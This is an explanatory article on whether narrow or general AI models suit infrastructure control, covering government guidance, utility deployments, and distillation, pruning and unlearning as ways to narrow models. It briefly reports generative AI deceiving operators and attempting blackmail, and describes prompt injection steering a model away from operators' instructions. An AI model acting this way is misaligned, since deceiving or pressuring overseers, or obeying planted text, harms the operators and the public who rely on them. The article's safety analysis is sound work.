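# Narrow or General AI Models for Critical Infrastructure Control

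## Where AI models sit in infrastructure control systems

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electric power, water supply, transport and nuclear plants. Computers have run much of this equipment for decades, mostly by following fixed rules that engineers wrote. Operators are now adding AI models, which learn their behavior from data instead. Some are narrow models, which handle one task or domain, such as predicting the next day's electricity demand. Others are general models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers train these on broad data, and they can do many unrelated tasks.

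People disagree about whether narrow or general models belong near the controls of a power station or a waterworks. Advocates of narrow models argue that a model cannot misuse a capability it lacks, and that engineers can check a smaller range of behavior more easily. Critics answer that narrow models fail in unusual conditions, which is when control matters most. How much either argument matters depends on what the model can access, because a model that opens valves poses quite different problems from one that reads maintenance logs.

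### A pumping station and its controls

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) used in offices. At a pumping station that lifts drinking water to a hilltop tank, sensors measure the water level in the tank, the pressure in the pipe and the current drawn by the pump motors. They send their readings to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer in a cabinet near the pumps. Many times a second, the PLC reads the sensors, applies its rules and sets its outputs. One rule might start a pump when the water level falls below two meters and stop it when the level reaches four meters, and these two values are called setpoints.

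Supervisory software, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects, stores and displays readings from this PLC and others across the network. People in a control room watch the displays, respond to alarms, and occasionally change a setpoint or start a pump by hand. If the link to the control room fails, the PLC can keep running on its current settings.

Protection is separate from control. A pump can destroy itself by running dry or burst a pipe by pushing against a closed valve, and the PLC itself may be the cause. The station therefore has another device, with its own sensor and a fixed limit, that cuts power to the motor when pressure or motor current crosses that limit. Engineers call this a trip. The device acts without a command from the PLC, the SCADA software or the operator, and the pump normally stays off until someone has found the cause and reset the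 device. In a substation, protective relays do the same job for a faulty power line by opening a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second. Chemical plants and reactors have larger versions, known in industry as safety instrumented systems. Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on such equipment working correctly.

### Some terms from machine learning

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Fine-tuning trains a working model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error, often in a simulator, using a score that is higher for better results.

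A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training stages: pretraining on a very large amount of text, fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, and a last stage that uses human preferences. The paper also points out that next-token prediction does not enforce the laws of physics or the limits of a power line, so a language model can write a fluent plan for running generators that the grid could not carry out. An agent is software that lets a model act over many steps, for example by searching records or running other programs.

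### The Purdue levels

Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, a scale that runs from level 0, the physical equipment, to level 5, the corporate network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* sorts established and potential uses of AI by Purdue level. Nine government agencies from seven countries published it in December 2025, with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) as lead authors. The table below follows that paper, with the pumping station added.

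| Purdue level | At the pumping station | Example uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, motors, valves | Supply data for training predictive models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA and the operator's screens | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
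| 3: site-wide supervisory | The archive of past readings from all stations | Predictive models that estimate when equipment needs maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Work orders, budgets, planning | Language models and agents for business processes; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

CISA and ASD's ACSC write that predictive machine-learning models are typical of levels 0 to 3 and language models of levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the utility has exported from OT. Narrow models are therefore already closest to the equipment, and general models furthest from it. The agencies are describing common practice, which is shifting. They expect vendors to sell more "intelligent devices" with AI that can modify control, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* describes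 an analysis of how vendors are building AI into SCADA and other grid management software. Their table has no row for protection, but elsewhere the agencies include a class of safety instrumented systems in the automation that runs without machine learning.

### What the December 2025 guidance advises

The agencies wrote for owners and operators, and following their advice is voluntary. They first advise considering, before choosing a model, whether an established, simpler technology would do the job. The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency and one of the nine agencies, condensed the advice to six points, one of which is to adopt AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

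The guidance lists ten risks. Half of them concern the model and its data:

- Attackers may manipulate the model, its data or the software around it. One method is prompt injection, in which text planted in a language model's input works as an instruction.
- Good sensor data is hard to collect across scattered sites, and gathering it in one place gives attackers a target.
- Accuracy may drift as the plant changes. If the utility installs a stronger pump, a model trained on the old motor's current may misread the new one.
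- Engineers may be unable to explain an output, which makes errors harder to diagnose and decisions harder to audit.
- The model may be too unreliable for critical decisions, and it may hallucinate, meaning that it produces a plausible but false answer.

The other five arise when a utility adds the model to a working plant. False alarms distract operators and cause needless shutdowns. Staff come to depend on the model, overlook problems it fails to detect, and lose the skill of running the equipment by hand. Protocols and data formats may not match, the system grows more complex, and the utility may struggle to produce the audit trail that regulators require.

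The agencies ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with the base rate of real events. For example, suppose a pump fails once in 1,000 days, and a model correctly raises no alarm on 99% of healthy days. Over those 1,000 days, the control room would get about ten false alarms for a single real failure.

The guidance's firmest statement, made under reliability, is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies' reason is that such models may be unreliable and may hallucinate. They do not argue that a general model is dangerous because it has capabilities its job does not require. The statement is therefore good support for keeping language models out of protection, but much weaker support for using a narrow model there. Throughout, the agencies advise on techniques and uses. They do not compare a general model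 with a smaller one made from it by distillation (training the small model to reproduce the large one's outputs) or pruning (deleting parts of the network).

The agencies' advice on human approval depends on what the AI does. A recommendation to replace a bearing can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. An AI that directly influences control needs more caution because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. The agencies advise operators to limit such active control unless a human is in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI may respond too slowly for the equipment. Where AI does update control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state as triggers for human intervention. This works for decisions that take minutes, but a relay has to respond to a short circuit faster than a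 person could approve it.

The agencies also want every process that uses AI to have a fallback, meaning simpler automatic or manual control that takes over when operators do not trust the model. They recommend that operators set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to non-AI control, document how to bypass or replace the AI, and add its failures to their existing functional safety and incident response procedures. At the pumping station, the fallback could be returning to the two-meter and four-meter rule or sending someone to run the pumps. Manual control requires someone who still knows how to run them, and the agencies list maintaining human skills among the benefits of keeping people involved in decisions.

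Other advice concerns how operators connect, test and buy the AI. Operators should send data out of the OT network to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in, which an attacker could use. They should test it on separate equipment first and move to the live plant only after enough trials. Contracts should require vendors to disclose the AI in their products and let operators disable it. These measures apply equally to narrow and general models.

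### Forecasting, advising and acting

For safety, how a model's output is used matters at least as much as the model's Purdue level, which shows only where the model sits. A model in a forecasting role estimates quantities such as tomorrow's demand or the remaining life of a pump. In an advising role, it answers an operator's questions or proposes an action, and a person decides what to do. In an acting role, it sends commands to equipment.

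Forecasting is the most established of the three. Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) reports that power utilities use AI to predict demand and prioritize maintenance, though uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. King's *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) describes utilities in the state using it for inspections, outage modeling and customer service. In September 2026, the state's regulator decided to require utilities to report on AI twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Regulators worry that greater use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI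 use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026). For water, Water Online's *How AI-Powered Predictive Maintenance Is Reducing Downtime In Water Treatment Plants* presents the same kind of forecasting as a way to avoid sudden failures of pumps, blowers and dosing units.

General models have come closest to the control room as advisers. In 2025, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was still mainly describing what machine learning could do for its operators. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) proposes real-time recommendations to help them decide faster. By 2026, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) was using language-model agents daily. CAISO coordinates reliability for much of the western United States and receives more than 500 requests a day to take generators out of service, plus about 200 for transmission lines. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*,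 Khuhro reports that the agents analyze over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and that human reviewers keep final authority. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which built the system with CAISO, and does not report how often the agents miss problems.

Khuhro also distinguishes general-purpose AI from what OATI calls "energy-native" AI. Asked which outages affect "COI", a general chatbot might read the term as "certificate of insurance", while the energy-native system returns outages on the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission link. This advantage does not make the model narrow, because a general model with the right data and permissions could also meet OATI's criteria, which include grid data, links to the operator's records, auditability and human authority.

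The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026), a research body for the power industry, describes its test application, aLLarMa, which answers plain-English questions about grid alarms and, in its latest version, suggests basic actions. The application keeps operational data separate from the language model. A utility can run it with an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own server or connect it to a leading commercial model. EPRI states that the design eliminates hallucinations, but its presentation includes no test results to support this strong claim. Choi, in *Control Room of the Future*, presents a similar alarm assistant from a US national laboratory, also with a model on site. More such tools are on the way. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports US government funding for AI that supports grid operators in real time.

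Nuclear plants have quickly adopted AI advisers, mostly for paperwork. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) covers the August release of NIVA, an assistant that Atomic Canyon developed with three industry organizations. It answers questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* report that nearly all of the 94 US reactors have had the chance to adopt AI this year and most have done so. The report adds that the language models of NIVA and its competitor Nuclearn are supervised by humans and kept well away from plant operations.

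Water utilities seem less far along. At a 2026 industry conference, the director of Charlotte Water described employees who worry about AI and managers who are still looking for useful applications, according to Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*. In *Building The Augmented Operator*, Newton advises managers to train certified operators to supervise automation and question model outputs.

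Examples of AI acting on equipment are much rarer. Verdantix's *Market Insight*, a consultancy's study of grid operations, finds that real-time autonomous control remains limited because of security, regulatory and operational risks. In water, the company RLCore has launched a product that keeps learning while it adjusts a treatment plant alongside the existing controls, according to Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*. The launch does not show that plants are using the product, and a model that keeps learning gradually comes to differ from the one engineers tested. The grid practitioners on the panel that Khuhro describes preferred not to let models update themselves on live data for a similar reason.

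The clearest case is a test on PUR1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, which Idaho National Laboratory announced in July 2026 in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). The team first adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho through an automatic control loop, then made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model. The system calculated movements of an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and nobody on site moved the rods by hand. The reactor's own safety controls could override the system throughout, much as the trip device can at the pumping station. PUR1 was running steadily during the test, so the result is little guide to how such a model would handle a serious disturbance at a commercial plant. The Department of Energy and Microsoft are pursuing automated reactor control further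 in a $60 million partnership, according to Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*.

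## What makes a model narrow, and how one is made

The reinforcement learning model in the PUR1 test had only one task, working out how to move a control rod. The language models that check outage requests at CAISO could also translate a letter or write a computer program. A narrow model is one whose capabilities, not only its instructions or permissions, are limited to one task or domain. A capability is anything the model can do when given suitable input, whether or not it does so in normal use.

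Under this definition, a model is narrow if a stranger with a copy of its parameters could use it only for the job it was installed for and closely related jobs, even if they could write any prompt and connect any software to it.

### Size, prompts, permissions and fine-tuning

A small model isn't necessarily narrow, though people often assume it is. SmolLM2-360M is a language model with about 360 million parameters, tiny by current standards, but its abilities are general, if modest. *SmolLM2* (2025), from its developer Hugging Face, reports that the largest model in the family was trained on web text mixed with mathematics, code and examples of following instructions. *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) reports that the 360-million version was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and that it correctly answered 70% of a set of easy school science questions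 and 71% of a set about everyday physical tasks.

The same model, SmolLM2-360M, scored close to chance in a different evaluation. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), it scored 26% on science questions and 26% on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from many subjects, where guessing gives 25%. The science questions were harder on average than those in the earlier evaluation, but the gap between the model's scores is so large that the two evaluations probably also presented the questions differently. A score at chance on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Qwen3-0.6B, with about 600 million parameters, scored 75% and 50% on the same two tests, so a small model can be both broad and fairly competent.

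A restricted prompt changes even less. An instruction to answer only questions about pump alarms changes the text the model reads but none of its parameters. This is why prompt injection works, since planted text can lead the same unchanged model away from the operator's instructions.

Permissions in the surrounding software limit what a model can reach. A language model with no connection to the PLC cannot start a pump, even if it knows how to. This often protects better than any change to the model itself, but the limit is part of the installation rather than the model, so a changed network setting can remove it.

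Fine-tuning on one task is the easiest of the four to confuse with narrowing because it does change the parameters. It teaches the model to do one thing well, and other abilities may fade, but nothing in the procedure requires them to. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that most of today's domain-specific models are fine-tuned general models, so a vendor's label such as "energy model" is little guide to what else the model can do.

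The EU's AI Act also defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with ten times that amount is not general-purpose if all it can do competently is transcribe speech. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies a general model, such as by fine-tuning it, takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. These rules determine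 who has to file which documents, and the guidelines are not binding, so they cannot settle an engineering question, but they do show that regulators ran into the same confusions.

### Training from scratch

The most direct way to make a narrow model is to start with random parameters and train only on data from the domain. Engineers commonly build demand forecasters this way. The model easily meets the definition of narrow, and nobody has to remove unwanted capabilities because it never learned them. However, it may not perform well enough, because some skills may be very hard to learn without simpler ones to build on.

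Michaud and colleagues tested this with an artificial task built on parity, which is whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Each input had 64 ordinary bits and four switches, each assigned to its own group of four bits. With one switch on, the network had to give the parity of that switch's group. With all four on, it had to give the parity of all 16 assigned bits, which is the composite skill. Parity is hard to learn because a network that tracks only 15 of the 16 bits does no better than guessing.

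The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple skills and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite skill within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the composite skill alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks, which had two hidden layers, computed the four group parities in the first layer and combined them in the second. This would turn a 16-bit problem into a few 4-bit problems. It can't be the full explanation, because networks with one hidden layer also learned the composite skill from the mix in 19 of 40 runs.

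They call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that developers don't need to train self-driving cars on a broad collection of text. Another reason for caution is that the "broad" mix contained only the parts of the skill the network was meant to learn. At the pumping station, the equivalent would be to train a controller on holding the tank level and on limiting pipe pressure before asking it to do both during a surge in demand. The result is a good argument for varied training within a domain, but a much weaker one for starting from a model that was also trained on unrelated text.

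### Distillation

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns to imitate another, called the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the form that most later work uses. The paper's main idea is that a teacher's output contains more information than its final answer.

Suppose that pressure is rising in a water main and a teacher has to choose between three actions for a relief valve. It gives each action a score: 4 for opening the valve halfway, 2 for opening it fully and 0 for keeping it shut. A formula called softmax turns scores into probabilities:

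pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of action i, and T is a number called the temperature, which is normally 1. At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1. Their sum is 63, so opening halfway gets a probability of 54.6 / 63, or 0.87. At temperature 2, the scores are first halved to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities move closer together.

| Action | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
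|---|---|---|---|
| Open halfway | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Open fully | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Keep shut | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

An ordinary training label would identify only the right action, opening the valve halfway. The teacher's probabilities also show the student that opening it fully would be a smaller mistake than keeping it shut. At temperature 1, the probabilities of these two other actions are too small to have much influence on training. At temperature 2, they add up to a third, so the student has to get them right as well. The softer probabilities also show how close the decision was. As *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains for images, high probabilities on several answers suggest that the case lies near the boundary between them.

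To train the student, engineers need a single number for how far its probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, with both sets of probabilities taken at the same temperature:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly and positive otherwise. Suppose a student scores the three actions 4, 0 and 2. Its highest-scoring action is the same as the teacher's, but unlike the teacher, it scores keeping the valve shut above opening it fully. Training on labels cannot detect this problem, because the student and the teacher both give the correct action a probability of 0.87. The KL divergence at temperature 2 does detect it. The first action contributes nothing, the second adds 0.24 and the third subtracts 0.09, for a total of about 0.15.

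Training then adjusts each of the student's scores in proportion to (qᵢ − pᵢ) / T. Here it raises the score for opening fully, lowers the score for keeping shut by the same amount, and leaves the score for opening halfway unchanged.

If correct labels are available, engineers usually combine both kinds of training:

loss = w · T² · KL(p‖q) + (1 − w) · (ordinary loss on the label, at T = 1)

The weight w sets the balance between the teacher's outputs and the label, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with much less weight on the label. Raising the temperature shrinks the adjustments from the teacher's outputs by a factor of roughly T², and multiplying by T² compensates. With this factor, the penalty for the student's wrong ranking is about 0.62 at temperature 2 and 0.20 at temperature 1, so softening makes the same mistake count about three times as much. (Hinton and colleagues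 wrote the first term as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student.) After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

The best temperature depends on the student's size. In experiments on handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units in each hidden layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while students with only 30 units did best between 2.5 and 4. A very small student seems to gain from ignoring the teacher's least likely answers. A large network made 67 errors on the test digits. A smaller one made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when it also had to match the large network's softened outputs.

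A language model chooses among tokens instead of valve positions, and the same loss applies at each position in the text. The student is narrowed by its limited size and the choice of examples on which it has to match the teacher, not by the loss formula. But leaving something out of the examples doesn't reliably keep the student from learning it. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from one student's training images. After they corrected that student's general bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had apparently learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

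### Pruning

Michaud and colleagues chose which parts of a trained network to delete by removing one neuron (a small computing unit) at a time and measuring how much the error on the wanted task changed. They deleted the neurons whose removal changed the error least. A large language model has too many neurons to test one by one, so they estimated each removal's effect from the model's gradients, which show how the error responds to small changes in the parameters. Pruning usually damages the wanted skill too, but further training on the narrow task, called recovery training, repairs it.

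They compared pruning with distillation and with training from scratch on two narrow tasks. One was recognizing even digits, starting from a network that could recognize all ten digits. Pruning reached the 97% accuracy target with fewer neurons and fewer training examples than the other methods. Only pruning consistently produced networks that met the target with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

The other task was predicting the next token in Python code. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters, and trained it further on Python. For comparison, they trained new models on the same kind of text, some from scratch and some by distillation from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at temperature 2. For a given model size and amount of Python text, pruning gave much better predictions than training new models. The researchers call this finding tentative,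 partly because they did not tune the settings for the language-model runs.

The comparison also favors pruning because it counts only the new Python text. The pruned model started with what it had learned in its original training, while the distilled students started with random parameters. This is the right comparison for a utility that can download a general model for free, but it is much weaker evidence about which method is better in principle.

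After recovery training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed to matter least. The carefully pruned models were better at first, but the training closed the gap. One model with half its neurons removed returned to its original error on Python after about 5,400 training steps, and by then its randomly pruned counterpart had almost exactly the same error. Random deletion should have done far worse if the model kept Python in one set of neurons and everything else in another. The skills seem to be spread across the network and mixed together, at least as far as this way of choosing neurons can detect, which may make it harder to cut a model down to one skill.

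A pruned model is therefore not necessarily narrow. Michaud and colleagues did not measure what their pruned digit and Python models could still do outside their tasks, and they list this as a limitation. They did measure it on the parity task, using networks that had learned two separate composite skills. They pruned each network as far as they could while keeping one skill. In many cases, a little further training partly recovered the other skill, but how much survived varied a lot between networks.

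In *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) pruned larger language models into experts for a particular language, subject and task, such as summarizing Korean legal texts. Their method deletes a neuron only if it has little effect on each of these, and it uses no recovery training. With a quarter of Llama3-8B's parameters pruned, the experts kept between 83% and 92% of the original's average scores on tests of their specialties. They also kept about 80% of its average score on general tests of science questions, school mathematics and exam knowledge. Zhao and colleagues present this remaining general ability as a strength, since they wanted a cheaper model that stays useful, but it makes their experts smaller general models by the definition used here.

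### Unlearning

With unlearning, an engineer decides what the model should lose instead of what it should keep. A typical method trains the model to do badly on one set of examples while maintaining its performance on another.

Michaud and colleagues tried a variant that needs only examples of the wanted skill. They trained their parity networks on that skill while penalizing the size of each neuron's connections, so that the connections of neurons the skill did not need shrank toward zero. After 10,000 steps of this training, they could no longer recover the other skill from the pruned networks, whatever the amount of pruning. This worked on a very small network, but the results on Llama-3.2-1B were mixed. There, the same penalty made pruning less damaging but slightly worsened the model's predictions, and plain pruning followed by recovery training was more efficient.

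Most unlearning isn't meant to produce a narrow model. If an engineer makes a language model forget how to attack a PLC, the model can still translate, write software and discuss history. To make it narrow by unlearning, the engineer would need a list of everything else it can do, and nobody has such a list. Researchers also dispute how often unlearning removes a capability rather than only hiding it.

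### Does a strong narrow model have to start from a general one?

Pruning starts from a general model, and distillation needs a teacher at least as capable as the student should be. If these are the best ways to make a strong narrow model, utilities that want narrow models will need somebody to keep building general ones.

There are practical reasons to build a narrow model from a general one. For a very large image collection, Hinton and colleagues designed specialist networks that each told apart a group of easily confused categories, such as types of mushroom. Specialists overfit easily, memorizing their few examples instead of learning a pattern. Each one therefore started from a copy of the generalist's parameters, so it didn't have to relearn basic visual features, and half of its training examples came from outside its specialty. Infrastructure has a similar shortage of examples, because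 serious failures are rare.

The study by Michaud and colleagues still leaves the question open, mainly because it did not measure whether general abilities survived the pruning. A test of Python alone cannot show this. A pruned Llama model may predict Python well because it still understands English comments, arithmetic and the subjects that programs deal with. In that case, its strength comes from those general abilities, and nobody has yet made a strong narrow model by this route. But if the model has lost them and kept its Python skill, engineers can start with a general model and remove the other abilities afterwards.

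The poor results of the models trained from scratch also don't prove that training from scratch can't work. Those models were trained on a limited amount of Python text, without the deliberate progression from simple to difficult skills that made the difference on the parity task. A fair test would give both routes the same total amount of training, include such a progression, and measure skills inside and outside the domain.

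Michaud and colleagues trace the uncertainty to an unsolved question about how language models work. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, engineers should be able to transfer the ones they need into a specialized model. But if its competence comes from a single general method of solving problems, a narrow model that performs as well may be hard to make. The question hardly matters for forecasting demand or spotting a worn bearing, since narrow models already do such work. It matters more for jobs like diagnosing an unfamiliar combination of alarms, where it is hard to predict which knowledge will be relevant.

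### Three hard cases

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) turned SmolLM2-360M into a model that moves control rods in a simulated reactor. They first continued its training on strings of six numbers that described valid rod movements. They then fine-tuned it by training a small set of added parameters on strings that also contained the starting and target power. The finished model takes these two power levels and outputs a rod command. It did well in simulation under the conditions it was trained for.

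In use, this model does one thing, but whether it is narrow depends on how much of SmolLM2's broad training survived. Lee and colleagues present results on rod commands and reactor power, not language. It would be easy to test the model on ordinary questions and pieces of code, and then fine-tune it briefly on text to see how quickly its old abilities return. Until someone does, "specialized" is a safer word for it than "narrow". SmolLM2's abilities were limited to begin with. By the usual estimate, SmolLM2-360M took about 10²² operations to train, a tenth of the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, so it might not have counted as general-purpose under EU law even before the retraining.

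It is also unclear what the language model contributed. When Lee and colleagues skipped the stage with the six-number strings and fine-tuned SmolLM2 directly on the task, it succeeded in only 0.3% of trials. Their other two comparisons were simple proportional controllers. They did not compare their model with a network of the same design that learned rod commands starting from random parameters, which would show whether starting from a language model helped.

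A large model locked to one task by its interface is still a general model, although the installation is narrow. For example, a utility could connect a leading commercial model to a screen where operators can only pick an alarm from a list and read an explanation. The lock may be excellent protection, and for some purposes it may be all the utility needs. But it depends on the software around the model, so engineers have to check that software again after every update. If somebody connects the same model to a different interface, all its other abilities are available at once.

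A weather model is narrow even if it covers the whole globe, handles everything from monsoons to blizzards, and is expensive to train. The Commission gives a similar example, saying that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations is not general-purpose if it can only model weather patterns or physical systems. The boundary is less sharp for a model such as Aurora, which, according to Lee and colleagues, developers can fine-tune for weather, air quality, ocean waves and tropical cyclone tracks. These are several tasks in one domain, and whether that is too broad depends on the job. A grid operator who wants wind forecasts doesn't need wave forecasts, but the model's ability to produce them is hardly a concern.

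The weather model also shows that the range of a model's tasks is separate from its operating envelope, the range of conditions for which it was trained and tested. The global weather model and a demand forecaster trained and tested only on mild winters in one city are both narrow because they have few tasks. But the weather model has a very wide envelope, and only the demand forecaster is likely to forecast poorly in the first hard frost.

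## The argument for narrow models, and whether unneeded capabilities are a hazard

Nobody can get a weather model to write a fraudulent email, whatever they feed into it. Advocates of narrow models want the same kind of assurance about the models near pumps and reactors. Their argument has five premises:

1. A control task needs few capabilities.
2. Each unneeded capability, meaning something the model can do that its job does not require, adds ways to cause harm.
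3. Narrowing the model takes the capability away for good.
4. The narrowed model does the task as reliably as a general one.
5. Engineers can verify its behavior more easily.

They conclude that infrastructure should run narrow models.

The argument depends mostly on the first four premises. If a narrowed model quickly relearns the capabilities it lost, the utility owns a general model that only looks narrow. If it makes more mistakes than the general model did, the utility has accepted a common kind of harm to avoid a rare one. Easier verification would strengthen the argument, but a utility could reasonably choose a narrow model without it.

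On their own, the claims that control needs few capabilities and that extra ones are dangerous would always favor a float switch over a neural network, because the switch has fewer capabilities. Only the requirement for reliability prevents that conclusion. A model that forecasts tomorrow's demand lets the pumping station fill its tank overnight when power is cheap, which a rule based on two-meter and four-meter levels cannot do. Where the rule is good enough, both the argument and the December 2025 guidance favor it.

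### Who argues for narrow models

The argument's best-known proponents each defend only part of it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, made a short version of it in the *New York Times* in 2025, in a passage that circulated as *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*. He writes that the industry cannot guarantee that generative AI will follow its safety instructions, and that studies have documented such systems deceiving their operators and attempting blackmail. He says AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and Waymo's driving systems won't misbehave in that way because "their operating parameters are much narrower".

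The two examples carry different risks. A scientist can check a protein structure before using it, while a driving system moves a car through traffic. Neither system can blackmail anyone, but the driving system can hit a pedestrian. Marcus's point is about misconduct and doesn't address ordinary mistakes.

Michaud and colleagues make a more cautious version of this argument to motivate their pruning experiments. They argue that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities, such as those useful for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and may be easier to understand and verify. More speculatively, they suggest that a collection of narrow tools might be harder to lose control of, because a system needs a broad range of skills to operate autonomously in the world. Their experiments test how to make narrow models, but not whether such models are safer.

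Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each with a bounded task, instead of a single agent with broad goals. Drexler limits what a service does more than what it knows. A translation service, for instance, may need to know a great deal about the world. A general model confined to one job could therefore count as a service in Drexler's sense, so the proposal supports tight permissions at least as well as it supports narrow models.

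A different argument comes from safety engineering. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers have weakened the standards engineers apply to dangerous equipment. They say part of the problem is that developers rarely specify what a general model is for, and without a defined use, nobody can judge whether it is safe enough.

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, or 10⁻⁴ per person. To compare a control system with such a limit, engineers have to estimate how often it fails dangerously and how many people each failure kills. They can't do this for a model whose job could be anything, but they can for a pump controller. Suppose the controller causes a serious accident once in 1,000 years, and the accident kills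 one of the 10,000 people nearby. The risk to each person is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 10⁻⁷ a year, which is a thousandth of Starr's limit.

Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military uses, and they want general models to meet the established limits but do not ask utilities to replace those models. A utility can answer part of their objection by defining a specific job, such as explaining alarms from the plant's own manuals, and assessing a general model for that job. The assessment would not cover the model's other capabilities, and whether that matters depends on whether unneeded capabilities are dangerous.

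### Does a control task need few capabilities?

One way to judge this is to ask whether engineers can specify in advance the model's inputs, its outputs and what counts as a good result. They can for a pump controller, which takes in tank level, pressure and motor current and outputs a command to start or stop a pump. They can also do this for the reinforcement learning model that moved a control rod at PUR1, and for most forecasting models.

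The knowledge a model needs to advise operators is harder to specify. Suppose that one night the water level in a hilltop tank is falling although both pumps are running normally. A main may have burst, the level sensor may be stuck, a fire crew may be drawing water, or an intruder may have altered the readings. An experienced operator would compare the level with the flow, read that afternoon's maintenance notes and perhaps phone the fire service. A model that helped with all of this would have to understand free text and know something about sensors, pipes, fires and intruders, and nobody could have listed everything it would need to know beforehand.

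Utilities have some choice about where the task ends. A narrow model could flag a mismatch between level and flow and leave a person to explain it. The premise then holds, but the utility has to keep someone on shift who can work out the explanation.

Even if a model needs few capabilities to perform a task, it may need more to learn it. Michaud and colleagues observe that the best models at mathematics and coding also know about Roman history and cooking, but their parity experiment gives no evidence that a pump controller would benefit from such unrelated knowledge. So the premise looks sound for acting and forecasting, but doubtful for advice on unforeseen problems.

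### Error, outsiders and the model's own initiative

A model can cause harm by making a mistake at its job, by following an outsider who has found a way to steer it, or by taking a harmful approach that nobody asked for. Unneeded capabilities affect these three risks very differently.

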